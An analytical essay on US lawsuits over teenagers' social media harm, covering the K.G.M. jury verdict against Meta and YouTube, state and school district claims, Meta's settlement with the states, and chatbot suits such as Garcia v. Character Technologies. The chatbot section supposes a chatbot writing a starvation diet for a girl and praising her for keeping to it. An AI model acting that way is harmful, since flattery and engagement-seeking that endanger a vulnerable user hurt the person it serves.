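Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google could run the trial far more easily. They have the users, the posts and the logs, and they already test ranking changes on random groups. They could follow the model of the 2020 election trials, in which the company changed the feeds and academics published the results. A company's lawyers might object that a finding of harm would become the plaintiffs' best evidence, and Meta's decision to stop Project Mercury suggests it is reluctant to take that risk. But a large trial that found no harm would be better evidence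 for the defence than anything the companies have now. A regulator could require such a trial, or the parties could make it a condition of a settlement.

The watch-time group would keep something close to the feed that many teenagers already have, and the other groups would try a possible improvement. This would avoid the wrong of giving children a feed designed to hurt them. The researchers could stop early if one group did clearly worse.

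Randomising individual girls would still miss one effect of the objective. People who post for a living learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it, so over several years the objective changes the pool of posts as well as their order. Both groups in a trial would see posts from that altered pool, so comparing them would not measure its effects. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own study, since the newest-first tweets came from people who were already writing for Twitter's ranking.

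Even an experiment that found harm would not decide an individual case. If the ranking raised depression from 9 in 100 girls to 10, the probability that it caused any one girl's depression would be only 10%.

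## The first jury verdict: K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Kaley G.M., identified in court papers as K.G.M., blamed Instagram and YouTube for her anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia. When the trial began in Los Angeles, she was 20, worked as a personal shopper at Walmart, and lived with her mother in her childhood home in Chico, California. Jurors could not determine from studies of thousands of people what had happened to her in particular. Her lawyers had to link her harms to the two apps, and specifically to the parts that Section 230 left open to challenge.

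### Her use of the apps and her illness

K.G.M. discovered YouTube at six, through videos of people playing a children's game called Animal Jam. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*, reports that she opened her own YouTube account at eight and joined Instagram at nine. But Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she started using Instagram at 11. She later posted more than 200 videos and opened nearly two dozen accounts on the two apps.

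K.G.M. used extra accounts to like and comment on her own posts. She testified that notifications gave her a "rush" and that she went to the bathroom at school to check them (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). When she tried to limit her use, she said, "it wouldn't work and I just couldn't get off". On her heaviest day, she spent more than 16 hours on Instagram, according to The Republic.

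Clinicians had diagnosed K.G.M. with learning disorders by kindergarten, and she was harming herself by about the sixth grade. At 13 she spent about six months seeing Victoria Burke, a therapy trainee working for a school district. Burke first diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder, then changed the diagnosis to social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, The American Bazaar reported.

Timing is often the best evidence in an individual case. If a patient gets a rash the day after starting a drug, and it clears up when she stops, her doctor has good reason to blame the drug. K.G.M.'s lawyers had little evidence of this kind. She started using social media at six, which left hardly any earlier period for comparison, and she said she had never managed to quit. The main exception was her body dysmorphia, which she testified she had not felt before she used social media and filters. That fits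 the theory that filters caused it, but body dysmorphia usually begins in adolescence anyway.

### Getting the case to a jury

K.G.M.'s mother sued when K.G.M. was 17 and added YouTube as a defendant some months later. In 2025 Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each asked Judge Kuhl for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when there is no real dispute about the important facts. Kuhl refused all four requests in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), dated 5 November.

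Meta had also asked Kuhl to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings, including harm from recommended posts. Kuhl said California procedure did not allow it. At this stage she could dispose only of a whole legal claim, and K.G.M. had two, negligence and negligent failure to warn. Harms from different features were not separate claims. The companies therefore never got a ruling on whether the evidence against a single feature, such as autoplay, was strong enough by itself.

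The evidence that particular features had harmed K.G.M. came largely from her own testimony. She said in her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, that infinite scroll on Instagram had harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. She also testified that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure.

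K.G.M. is a good witness to her own intentions, because only she knows whether she meant to stop after one video when she watched ten. But she can't know how anxious she would have been at 15 if YouTube had not had autoplay.

Her lawyers added a report on what such features can do to young people, written by Kara Bagot, the child psychiatrist who had testified on general causation. In Snap's case, Kuhl reasoned that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M., because she had used the app and Bagot thought its features could cause harms like hers. This inference is generous to the plaintiff. In the earlier example, all 15 depressed heavy users had used an app that can cause depression, but only five of them would have avoided depression without it. But Kuhl did not have to find the inference convincing, only to decide whether the question was one for a jury.

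Meta argued that K.G.M. used Instagram rather than Facebook because she preferred Instagram's posts, so its content must have drawn her in. Kuhl answered that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might be relevant, but there was also evidence that Instagram's features affected why she continued. This distinction is fair, since content can explain why she first visited Instagram without explaining why she was still using it in the sixteenth hour.

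On the warning claim, neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a warning about Instagram's safety. Her mother learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes* and testified that she would not have let her daughter have a phone if she had known sooner. The companies pointed out that the family had not read the terms of service, but the plaintiffs' expert said a useful warning would be "large" and "prominently placed".

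The mother's testimony is plausible, though it is easier to be sure of such a decision in hindsight. K.G.M. later told the jury that most of her arguments with her mother had been about her phone, which suggests a warning would have been much more useful before K.G.M. had a phone than after.

### The evidence against the apps

TikTok and Snap settled shortly before the trial opened on 9 February 2026. The next day, Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke named autoplay, infinite scroll, filters and notifications as potentially addictive features (Swift, 2026, *YouTube opens trial defense in LA as Stanford psychiatrist flags addictive design*). Her testimony helped establish that the features could harm teenagers, and other witnesses then had to connect the features to K.G.M.

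Jurors saw internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the company's platforms. They also saw YouTube documents, including one in which the stated goal was "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and senior YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow all denied that their companies had designed products to addict people (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*).

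Mosseri told jurors he disagreed with the idea that anyone can be clinically addicted to social media (PBS News, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*, 2026). Zuckerberg asked, if people felt they were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" (quoted in The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). His argument depends on users being able to stop when they want to, as they can with most products, and that was the point in dispute.

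Burke testified that K.G.M.'s social media and her sense of self "were closely related", and that events on the apps could "make or break her mood". Burke had no opinion on whether Instagram had caused K.G.M.'s anxiety and body dysmorphia, according to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis* (2026). But under cross-examination she called K.G.M.'s experience of social media a "contributing factor". That helps a plaintiff when the legal test is whether a defendant contributed substantially to the harm. Burke had treated K.G.M. seven years earlier, before the lawsuit, so she had no obvious reason to favour either side.

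Burke's testimony is weaker evidence about design. She recalled that K.G.M. had often complained of bullying by other children online. Messages from bullies are third-party content, and they could strongly affect a 13-year-old's mood even on a platform without autoplay.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had an easier argument about filters, because Instagram supplied the filters itself. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, and his colleagues unrolled a canvas banner nearly 35 feet long, covered with photos she had posted. She said "almost all" of them had a filter. The lawyers also showed an old video in which she celebrated reaching 100 YouTube subscribers and then apologised for her "ugly appearance".

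The photos prove that she used filters constantly, but not whether the filters made her dislike her face or she used them because she already disliked it. Both could be true, and each would make the other worse.

#### Bagot's account

Bagot testified for four days and gave the fullest account of how the apps had affected K.G.M. She thought YouTube had prepared the child's brain for addiction to other platforms. Bagot said that as K.G.M. used social media more, her use and the stresses in her life made each other worse.

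The machete theory helped Lanier keep YouTube in the case, since K.G.M. had started there but used it less as she grew older. It is the weakest part of Bagot's account, because many children watch YouTube at six and never become addicted to anything. To show that YouTube had prepared K.G.M. for Instagram, Bagot needed a reason to think she would have used Instagram differently if she had not used YouTube first.

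The snowball explanation is more plausible. A girl who argues with her mother might go to her room and scroll, sleep badly, do worse at school the next day, and argue with her mother about that. In that cycle, the family and the app can both be substantial factors. But Bagot went further and said she did not think the outside stresses had contributed to the addiction itself. Her certainty seems hard to justify, since people often turn to compulsive habits when they are unhappy.

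Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told Bagot that she was the only doctor to have read K.G.M.'s records and concluded that K.G.M. was addicted to social media. The defence also pointed out that Bagot had spent only a few hours with K.G.M. and had never diagnosed a patient of her own with social media addiction. Bagot said she avoided the word "addiction" with young patients because it was stigmatising. She said K.G.M.'s other clinicians had not used the word either, but had recorded the symptoms that define an addiction.

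### The evidence that she would have been ill anyway

Phyllis Jones cross-examined K.G.M. for Meta. She focused on K.G.M.'s home life and played videos K.G.M. had taken of her mother yelling at her. Earlier that day, K.G.M. had said she would no longer call her mother's behaviour abuse, but she agreed under Jones's questioning that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive around the time K.G.M. was harming herself.

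Jones asked K.G.M. nearly 20 times to look at the transcript of her 2025 deposition. Many of the questions were about how a particular relative or event had affected her mental health. In court she said they had little or no effect, but in the deposition she had often said the opposite. She said she might have misspoken.

These contradictions hurt her credibility on the subject where her own account was the main evidence. They don't show that the apps were harmless, because a person can play down one cause of her illness and still be right about another.

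Meta also pointed out that none of K.G.M.'s therapists had diagnosed her with a social media addiction, treated her for one or told her to use Instagram less. Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026) describes another therapist, who treated her for years and never concluded that Instagram or YouTube was a root cause. Burke's notes mention social media mostly as a place where K.G.M. said she could be seen, unlike home or school.

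A therapist's failure to mention a problem is good evidence that it didn't exist only if she would have known about it. K.G.M. testified that she never told her clinicians about her overuse because she expected them to tell her to quit, and she didn't want to. If that is true, their records would look much the same whether or not she was addicted. Burke's notes could describe either a lonely girl who found comfort online or the start of the dependence that Bagot described.

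The defence's expert, the psychiatrist Sonia Krishna, testified that K.G.M.'s mental health would have been the same without social media. After a three-hour interview and a review of more than 200 medical records, she concluded that K.G.M. had used social media heavily but was not addicted. She blamed K.G.M.'s problems above all on genetics, along with learning disorders, a volatile family and bullying. Krishna said that K.G.M.'s anxiety predated her use of the apps and that her grades improved in high school when she got help with her learning disabilities.

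Better grades show that the learning disabilities mattered at school, but they are poor evidence of what caused body dysmorphia. Krishna was also at least as confident as Bagot about something neither could observe. Lanier attacked her on other grounds. He pointed out that she had no research background in addiction and accused her of asking K.G.M. leading questions. He also suggested that all of K.G.M.'s previous clinicians had thought social media contributed in some way. Krishna replied that they had "never once" tried to treat her social media use.

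YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, said K.G.M. watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, according to Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube its not social media addiction* (2026). She had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the site with infinite scroll. YouTube also said her medical records described only harmless uses, such as watching videos to help her sleep.

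An average of 29 minutes a day could include a period of much heavier use, such as two hours a day for one year followed by about six minutes a day for four. But the figure for Shorts is hard to reconcile with a claim that infinite scroll on YouTube had hurt her much. The case against YouTube depended more on autoplay, notifications, and her use as a young child.

#### Meta's question

In his closing argument, Schmidt told jurors that their only task was to decide whether K.G.M.'s struggles "would have existed without Instagram", according to The Jakarta Post's *US jury to begin deliberations in social media addiction trial* (2026). This but-for question concerns whether she would have struggled at all, not how severely.

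Suppose a doctor could score K.G.M.'s illness at 8 out of 10 and knew that it would have been 5 without Instagram. She would have struggled anyway, so the answer to Meta's question would favor Meta. But Instagram would still have caused three points of her illness, and California law generally allows a plaintiff to recover for the part of a condition that a defendant made worse. Kuhl had made the same point when ByteDance argued that K.G.M. was unwell before she used TikTok. Kuhl left a jury to decide whether TikTok had added to K.G.M.'s harms.

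No witness could measure those three points. Jurors had to choose between Krishna, who thought the apps made no difference, and Bagot, who thought they made a large difference.

### What the jurors were told and asked

In a jury instruction quoted by Calvert, Kuhl told the jurors that they could hold a company liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform. They could not hold it liable for letting third-party content appear there or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M.

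The part about recommendations was in line with Kuhl's 2024 ruling on challenge videos, and it excluded much of what an engagement objective does through ranking.

Jurors must have found the instruction hard to apply. They had heard about online bullying, which Krishna conceded might have hurt K.G.M. but described as "content". They were supposed to disregard that harm and consider only what the features had done. The instruction also gave them no way to classify a night when autoplay kept her watching videos that upset her. Under its wording, a juror could reasonably count that as harm from a feature.

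*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Kuhl also told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos. This instruction protects a company from jurors who disapprove of what its users post. But it can also weaken the company's defence on causation, because jurors who ignore content can't seriously consider whether content was the real cause.

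The jurors then answered yes to all seven questions about each company, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

| Question, in short | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the company negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform? | Which feature or practice was careless |
| 2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.? | Which illness it caused or worsened, and by how much |
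| 3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was dangerous for minors? | Whether it actually knew |
| 4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger? | Whether it actually knew |
| 5. Did it fail to warn adequately? | What an adequate warning would have been |
| 6. Would a reasonable company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely? | When, and whether to address the child or her parents |
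| 7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.? | Whether she or her mother would have acted on the warning |

On a third form, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, jurors gave one figure for all of K.G.M.'s damages and divided responsibility between the two companies. They also decided whether each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not.

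### The verdict

The jury of seven women and five men deliberated for more than 40 hours and returned its verdict on 25 March 2026. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each answer. Ten consistently sided with K.G.M. on liability and two with the companies.

The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. After hearing further evidence, they added $3 million in punitive damages.

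| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility split between Meta and YouTube, not its share of all the blame for K.G.M.'s illness. The form had lines only for those two companies, with none for her mother, the bullies, her genes, TikTok or Snap, and the two figures had to add up to 100%. If jurors thought the two apps had caused a tenth of her illness, and Instagram had caused most of that tenth, they could still have written 70 and 30.

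#### Did the jury find that a feature harmed her?

Calvert writes that the central finding was that third-party content was not what harmed K.G.M., and that the jury concluded design features were the problem. Neither statement appears on the verdict forms. Both follow from the instruction if the jurors obeyed it, but even then the jurors only had to find that the companies' carelessness contributed substantially to the harm, not that content was harmless.

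The forms do not name any feature either. Suppose four of the ten jurors in the majority blamed Instagram's filters, three blamed notifications and three blamed infinite scroll. All ten would answer yes to the first two questions, even though no more than four blamed the same feature. The actual jurors probably agreed more than this, but nobody can tell from their answers which feature persuaded them.

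The verdict is even weaker evidence that the engagement objective caused harm. None of the questions on the verdict forms mentions engagement, time spent or addiction. A juror could have voted for K.G.M. because filters made her dislike her face, or because Meta should have warned her mother, without thinking that the pursuit of viewing time harmed her. The internal documents gave jurors a reason to believe that Meta and YouTube wanted that time, but the forms did not require jurors to link that aim to her illness.

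The jury's answer on malice comes closest to a finding about the companies' objective, because it concerns their state of mind. But California's definition of malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a jury can find malice without deciding that a company meant to addict children. The malice question also covered whatever conduct the jurors had based liability on, which might have been the failure to warn.

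Kuhl could in principle have asked the jury about each feature separately, for example, "Was infinite scroll on Instagram a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" Later plaintiffs would have learned much more from the answers. But she had already ruled that the features did not amount to separate claims, and a list of features would have given the jurors more chances to disagree. Even a yes on infinite scroll would not have shown that the engagement objective caused the harm. For that, jurors would still have needed evidence of what Meta would have built if it had been trying to maximise something else.

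### The ruling of 9 June

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to enter judgment for them despite the verdict, or to order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued in court papers that K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech" by attacking "likes, notifications, and curated feeds", according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). They also said the punitive award could not stand because there was no evidence that YouTube had believed it was harming young people and carried on regardless. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to what other people had posted.

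Kuhl denied the motions in a 26-page ruling on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design harmed K.G.M., and she counted "social media addiction" itself among the harms, MediaPost reported. She wrote that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that she had repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal.

Kuhl's passage on YouTube is closer to a finding about the engagement objective than anything on the verdict forms, because it connects the goal, the features and the injury. According to MediaPost, she found substantial evidence that YouTube's features would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", whatever a child was watching. But she was describing what the evidence could support, and the jurors may have reached their verdict for other reasons.

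A judge can set aside a verdict only if no substantial evidence supports it. On a motion for a new trial, a California judge can weigh the evidence herself, but she must let the verdict stand unless she is convinced that the jury clearly should have decided differently. Kuhl's ruling therefore means that a reasonable jury could believe Bagot over Krishna, not that Bagot was right.

Kuhl also upheld the finding on warnings and the punitive damages. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, she wrote that Meta had never adequately warned minors about harms from the design features. The lawyers also quote her as finding evidence that Meta showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety and that YouTube put profit before safety.

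### The appeals

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, ABC News reported. These notices start the appeals, and the arguments come in later filings. Both companies had told Kuhl that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims, and a Meta spokesperson said in June that the company expected to win on those grounds. The companies could also challenge the evidence on causation, as Google did before the trial.

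Causation is probably a weaker argument for the companies on appeal than Section 230. Appeal judges do not hear witnesses again, and they usually defer to a jury that has chosen between two experts. But they interpret Section 230 for themselves and are not bound by Kuhl's reading. If K.G.M. lost on Section 230, that would not mean the apps did her no harm.

The broad questions on the verdict forms could now cause problems for both sides. In November 2025 Kuhl had distinguished a federal decision protecting the display of like counts, because the plaintiffs had not based their claims on that display. Yet jurors heard that K.G.M. used to trade likes to look popular, and YouTube's lawyers say she attacked likes. The forms don't show whether the jurors relied on like counts or curated feeds, so if the appeal court decides that the Constitution protects either one, it might order a new trial.

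The jury also found that the failure to warn was itself a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm, and a single award of $3 million covers both the design and warning claims. If the design claim fails, her lawyers can argue that the warning claim supports the whole sum. The companies would answer that jurors might have awarded less for a missing warning alone, and the verdict forms would not settle that question either.

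## Claims by states and schools that need no individual injury

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to explain one girl's illness, and much of the defence's best evidence came from her childhood. States and school districts can sue without showing what made a particular teenager ill. A state suing Meta can win under consumer protection law by showing that the company misled people or treated them unfairly, and a school district can sue over its own costs. Most of these claims still raise a causal question of their own.

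### False statements about safety

A deception claim is based on the company's own statement. Suppose a company announces that hardly any children see bullying on its app, when its own survey has found that one in five do. A state can use users' bullying posts as evidence that the announcement was false. Section 230 is a much weaker defence here because the company wrote the announcement and could have avoided liability by telling the truth or keeping quiet, without removing any posts.

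The 29 states in the federal case accused Meta of making more than a hundred deceptive statements. In 2018, for example, Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the states' claims to trial in June 2026.

She thought people could reasonably take Meta's denials to mean that it did not design its platforms in ways that cause teenagers to use them compulsively, to their detriment. To prove those denials false, the states would need evidence that Meta's design features do cause compulsive use, but they wouldn't need a diagnosis or a named teenager. Adam Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he didn't believe "the research suggests that our products are addictive." That statement is easier to test because a jury can compare it with the research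 he had seen.

Some states also require that a statement matter to consumers' decisions. One of the states' experts argued that people rely on a company's safety statements because they can't inspect such technical products themselves. This is also a causal claim, but it is much easier to believe that a reassuring statement affects a parent's decision than that autoplay causes an eating disorder.

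### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, after state investigators set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and approaches from adults that the accounts received. The state argued that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' safety and had taken advantage of children's inexperience. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe agreed on both points and set a penalty of $375 million.

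Under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a false statement can be deceptive if it merely tends to mislead people. Taking unfair advantage of someone's inexperience violates the act only if it is to that person's detriment, but detriment is much broader than illness. The penalty depends on the number of violations, at up to $5,000 each, so $375 million is the maximum for 75,000 violations, not an estimate of the harm that children suffered.

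The decoy accounts were good evidence of what a child might encounter on Instagram, but they couldn't show that an adult approached a child because Meta was trying to increase engagement. The jury did not have to decide that, or to separate Meta's design from the messages adults sent. The verdict is therefore strong evidence that Meta misled people about safety, but weak evidence that an engagement objective made anyone ill.

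### Unfair design and its profits

In an unfairness claim, a court judges a practice by its effect on consumers as a group. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small injuries to many people can add up to a substantial one. If a feature made each of a million teenagers lose 20 minutes of sleep a night, a state might win a claim on behalf of them all even though few of them could win a lawsuit alone.

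Claims that need no individual injury fit the research on social media, which mostly finds small average effects. An effect too small to explain one girl's depression could still mean thousands of extra cases in a large state. The state would have to prove general causation, but not specific causation.

Gonzalez Rogers had limited the states' unfairness claims to appearance-altering filters, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Meta argued that the states lacked adequate evidence that any of these caused harm. She disagreed and let the claims go to trial.

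Her reasoning on this point is thin. She did not explain how having several accounts makes a teenager's use compulsive. One document she cited suggested that tools such as Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". That is good evidence that Meta oversold the tools, but an ineffective reminder leaves a teenager no worse off than no reminder. The states therefore also needed to show that a better reminder would have helped.

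The but-for question arose again when the states sought disgorgement, a remedy that would make Meta give up the profits from its unlawful conduct. Their expert, Carl Saba, calculated the advertising profits associated with users who, as teenagers, had averaged more time a day on Meta's platforms than a given threshold. He used six thresholds, from half an hour to five hours. Meta objected that he had not shown that these teenagers would have stayed away if it had behaved differently. The judge left the dispute for trial.

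Meta's argument had merit, because if a girl uses Instagram for three hours a day and would have used it for two without the disputed features, only the third hour's profit comes from those features. But the company's own A/B tests could directly answer the legal question here, since they measure how much a feature increases use and don't have to measure illness.

One of the states' claims, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, required no proof of harm. The act requires certain online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Gonzalez Rogers ruled it undisputed that Meta had not followed the act's notice and consent rules, but left for trial whether the act applied to Meta.

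### One school district's costs

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. American lawyers have also brought public nuisance claims against makers of opioids and e-cigarettes. Breathitt County's school district, in rural Kentucky, sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for public nuisance and negligence. It argued that the apps' design made pupils use them compulsively, which disrupted its schools and cost the district money.

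The district didn't have to prove that any particular pupil was ill, but it had to link the apps' design to its own financial losses. It claimed $62,330 for phone holders, monitoring software and educational programmes, and $2,183 for property damage related to a TikTok challenge. Its largest past loss by far was the time of teachers and other staff, which it valued at $2.2 million to $3.0 million.

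The estimate of teachers' time came from a survey question about how many minutes social media took from teaching on a typical day, at several points going back to 2014. Few people can remember that accurately. The question also covered social media in general, so the answers could include time spent dealing with a cruel post as well as time spent stopping pupils from scrolling. The TikTok damage is even harder to blame on design, since the pupils were apparently copying something they had seen.

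In February 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this was enough for a trial. Kentucky, like California, asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A jury may infer this from circumstantial evidence that makes the cause probable, not just possible. The judge found evidence that each company had weak age checks, parental controls and time limits, and that pupils used the apps compulsively. In one survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". She concluded that a jury could infer that better controls would have reduced such use.

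That inference is strongest for age checks, because an 11-year-old who can't open an account can't check it every couple of minutes. It is weakest for time limits. The judge had already held that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default limits, so the district could complain only about missing or inadequate optional ones. Hardly any users turned on the optional Take a Break feature, so offering it years earlier would probably have made little difference in Breathitt's classrooms. The district's best answer is that Meta could have built an optional tool that more teenagers wanted to use.

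The companies also argued that the district had sued too late. Its superintendent had testified that from 2017 he spent about a fifth of his working time on social media problems. The judge answered that dealing with the content of posts did not show that he knew about the apps' design. This is a reasonable view of what he knew, but it makes the district's damages harder to prove. If he spent those hours in 2017 on content, a jury might well ask why it should blame design for similar hours that other staff spent.

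The warning claim was easier for the district. Kentucky courts presume that people would have heeded a proper warning, so the companies had to produce evidence that Breathitt would have ignored one. They pointed out that the district still used social media to communicate with parents and pupils. That argument is weak, because a school can announce a snow day on Facebook and still lock up phones during lessons. The high school bought phone containers for the 2023–24 school year, and it might have bought them earlier if the companies had warned it.

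The district also wanted the companies to pay for a 15-year plan to deal with the effects on its pupils. It settled in May, before a jury heard the case, for a reported $27 million, nearly nine times its highest estimate of past losses.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The states' trial in August 2026 ended in its second week, when Mosseri had only begun to testify and Mark Zuckerberg had not yet appeared. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the settlement covers 47 states and that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

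The California Attorney General puts Meta's payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. New Jersey's attorney general gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) gives a figure of about $18 billion, which neither attorney general's figures account for. If the total is $17 billion, Meta would pay less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

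Judge Gonzalez Rogers has probably approved the agreement. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* describes it as approved, and PPC Land reports that the judgment was entered on 26 August, although the Daily Journal later reported that the agreement still awaited her approval.

California's announcement mentions no admission by Meta. Virginia's attorney general accused Meta of having "intentionally deceived the public", but this was not a finding by the court. Meta described the changes as building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens".

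The $17 billion Meta agreed to pay over ten years is poor evidence that its design harmed anyone. According to AEI, the four states at trial wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. If Meta thought it had a one in ten chance of paying that much, its expected loss was $20 billion, so settling could have made sense even if it was sure of its innocence. The payment also settled the claims over deception and children's data, which the states could have won without proving that anyone became ill.

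The agreement shows more of what the states wanted Meta to change. The table compares its main terms for users under 18 with Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on similar features in the school districts' cases.

| What Meta must do | Could school districts sue over a similar feature? |
|---|---|
| Limit use to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit | No, not over the lack of a default limit |
| Block use from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block | No |
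| Turn off notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | No, if the alerts concern other people's posts |
| Offer a feed that is not personalised | No, not over algorithms that promote addictive engagement |
| Ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | Yes |
| Improve age checks and parents' tools | Yes |
| Stop showing the number of likes | Not among the features she listed |

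The states therefore obtained by agreement several changes that a school district could not have demanded in its lawsuit. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The agreement mostly limits how long and how late teenagers can use the apps. None of the terms California lists would stop Meta from ranking posts by predicted engagement. Only the non-personalised feed directly changes how Meta orders posts, and teenagers have to choose it. Few of them chose to hide like counts when Meta made that optional.

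It could also produce better evidence about the features. Meta says the new protections will apply automatically in participating states and territories, and California's list of participants does not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and mental health in those three states with changes elsewhere, much as economists used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges. Teenagers on both sides of a state border would have access to largely the same posts.

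Such a study couldn't show which feature caused an improvement, because Meta has to change several together. It could also understate the benefit of spending less time on social media, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram may open TikTok, as Meta warns. The results would come too late for the Tucson and Charleston school districts. The settlement leaves their claims open, and their trial is due to begin in February 2027.

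## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

Suppose the 14-year-old who watched dieting videos had instead asked a chatbot how to lose weight, and it wrote her a starvation diet, praised her for keeping to it, and ended each message by offering to plan the next day's meals. The diet would have come from a model the company trained, so her lawyers would not have to separate the app's design from other people's posts.

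Section 230 would also matter less, because it protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. A lawyer and a privacy consultant argue in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) that a chatbot's output comes directly from the company's own algorithm and training data, so the company probably can't claim to be a neutral host. The company might still try to claim this when its chatbot copies a passage from a website, but it could hardly do so when the chatbot writes a diet for a particular girl.

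The company would rely more on the First Amendment, arguing that the chatbot's messages are speech and that the girl had a right to receive them.

Her lawyers would also have better evidence of what she saw. The families in the Charleston case needed to know which posts Facebook had recommended to the gunman. A chatbot's log can contain every message on both sides and when it was sent, but it can't show what she would have done without the chatbot.

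The girl's lawyers could blame the diet itself (an output), the lack of any check that would have stopped it (a missing safeguard), or a memory that let the chatbot bring up her weight every day (a product feature). They could also blame training that rewarded the model for pleasing users or keeping them talking (an objective). All four could have contributed, but proving one does not prove the others.

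### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a boy from Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk with invented characters, and one of those he talked with came from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

Garcia mainly blamed the product's features. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app manipulated users with characters realistic enough to pass for real people, and even lovers. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) also blamed a memory feature that builds a psychiatric profile of each child. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, treats her suit as one of many online addiction cases.

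Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the lawsuit. In a passage quoted by AEI, the company argued that courts had consistently rejected negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. It also invoked its users' right to receive speech. The first argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a song or a film, because a chatbot composes each message in reply to what a particular user has just written.

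In May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text. Conway wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech, but she didn't rule that it wasn't. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Legal Reader.

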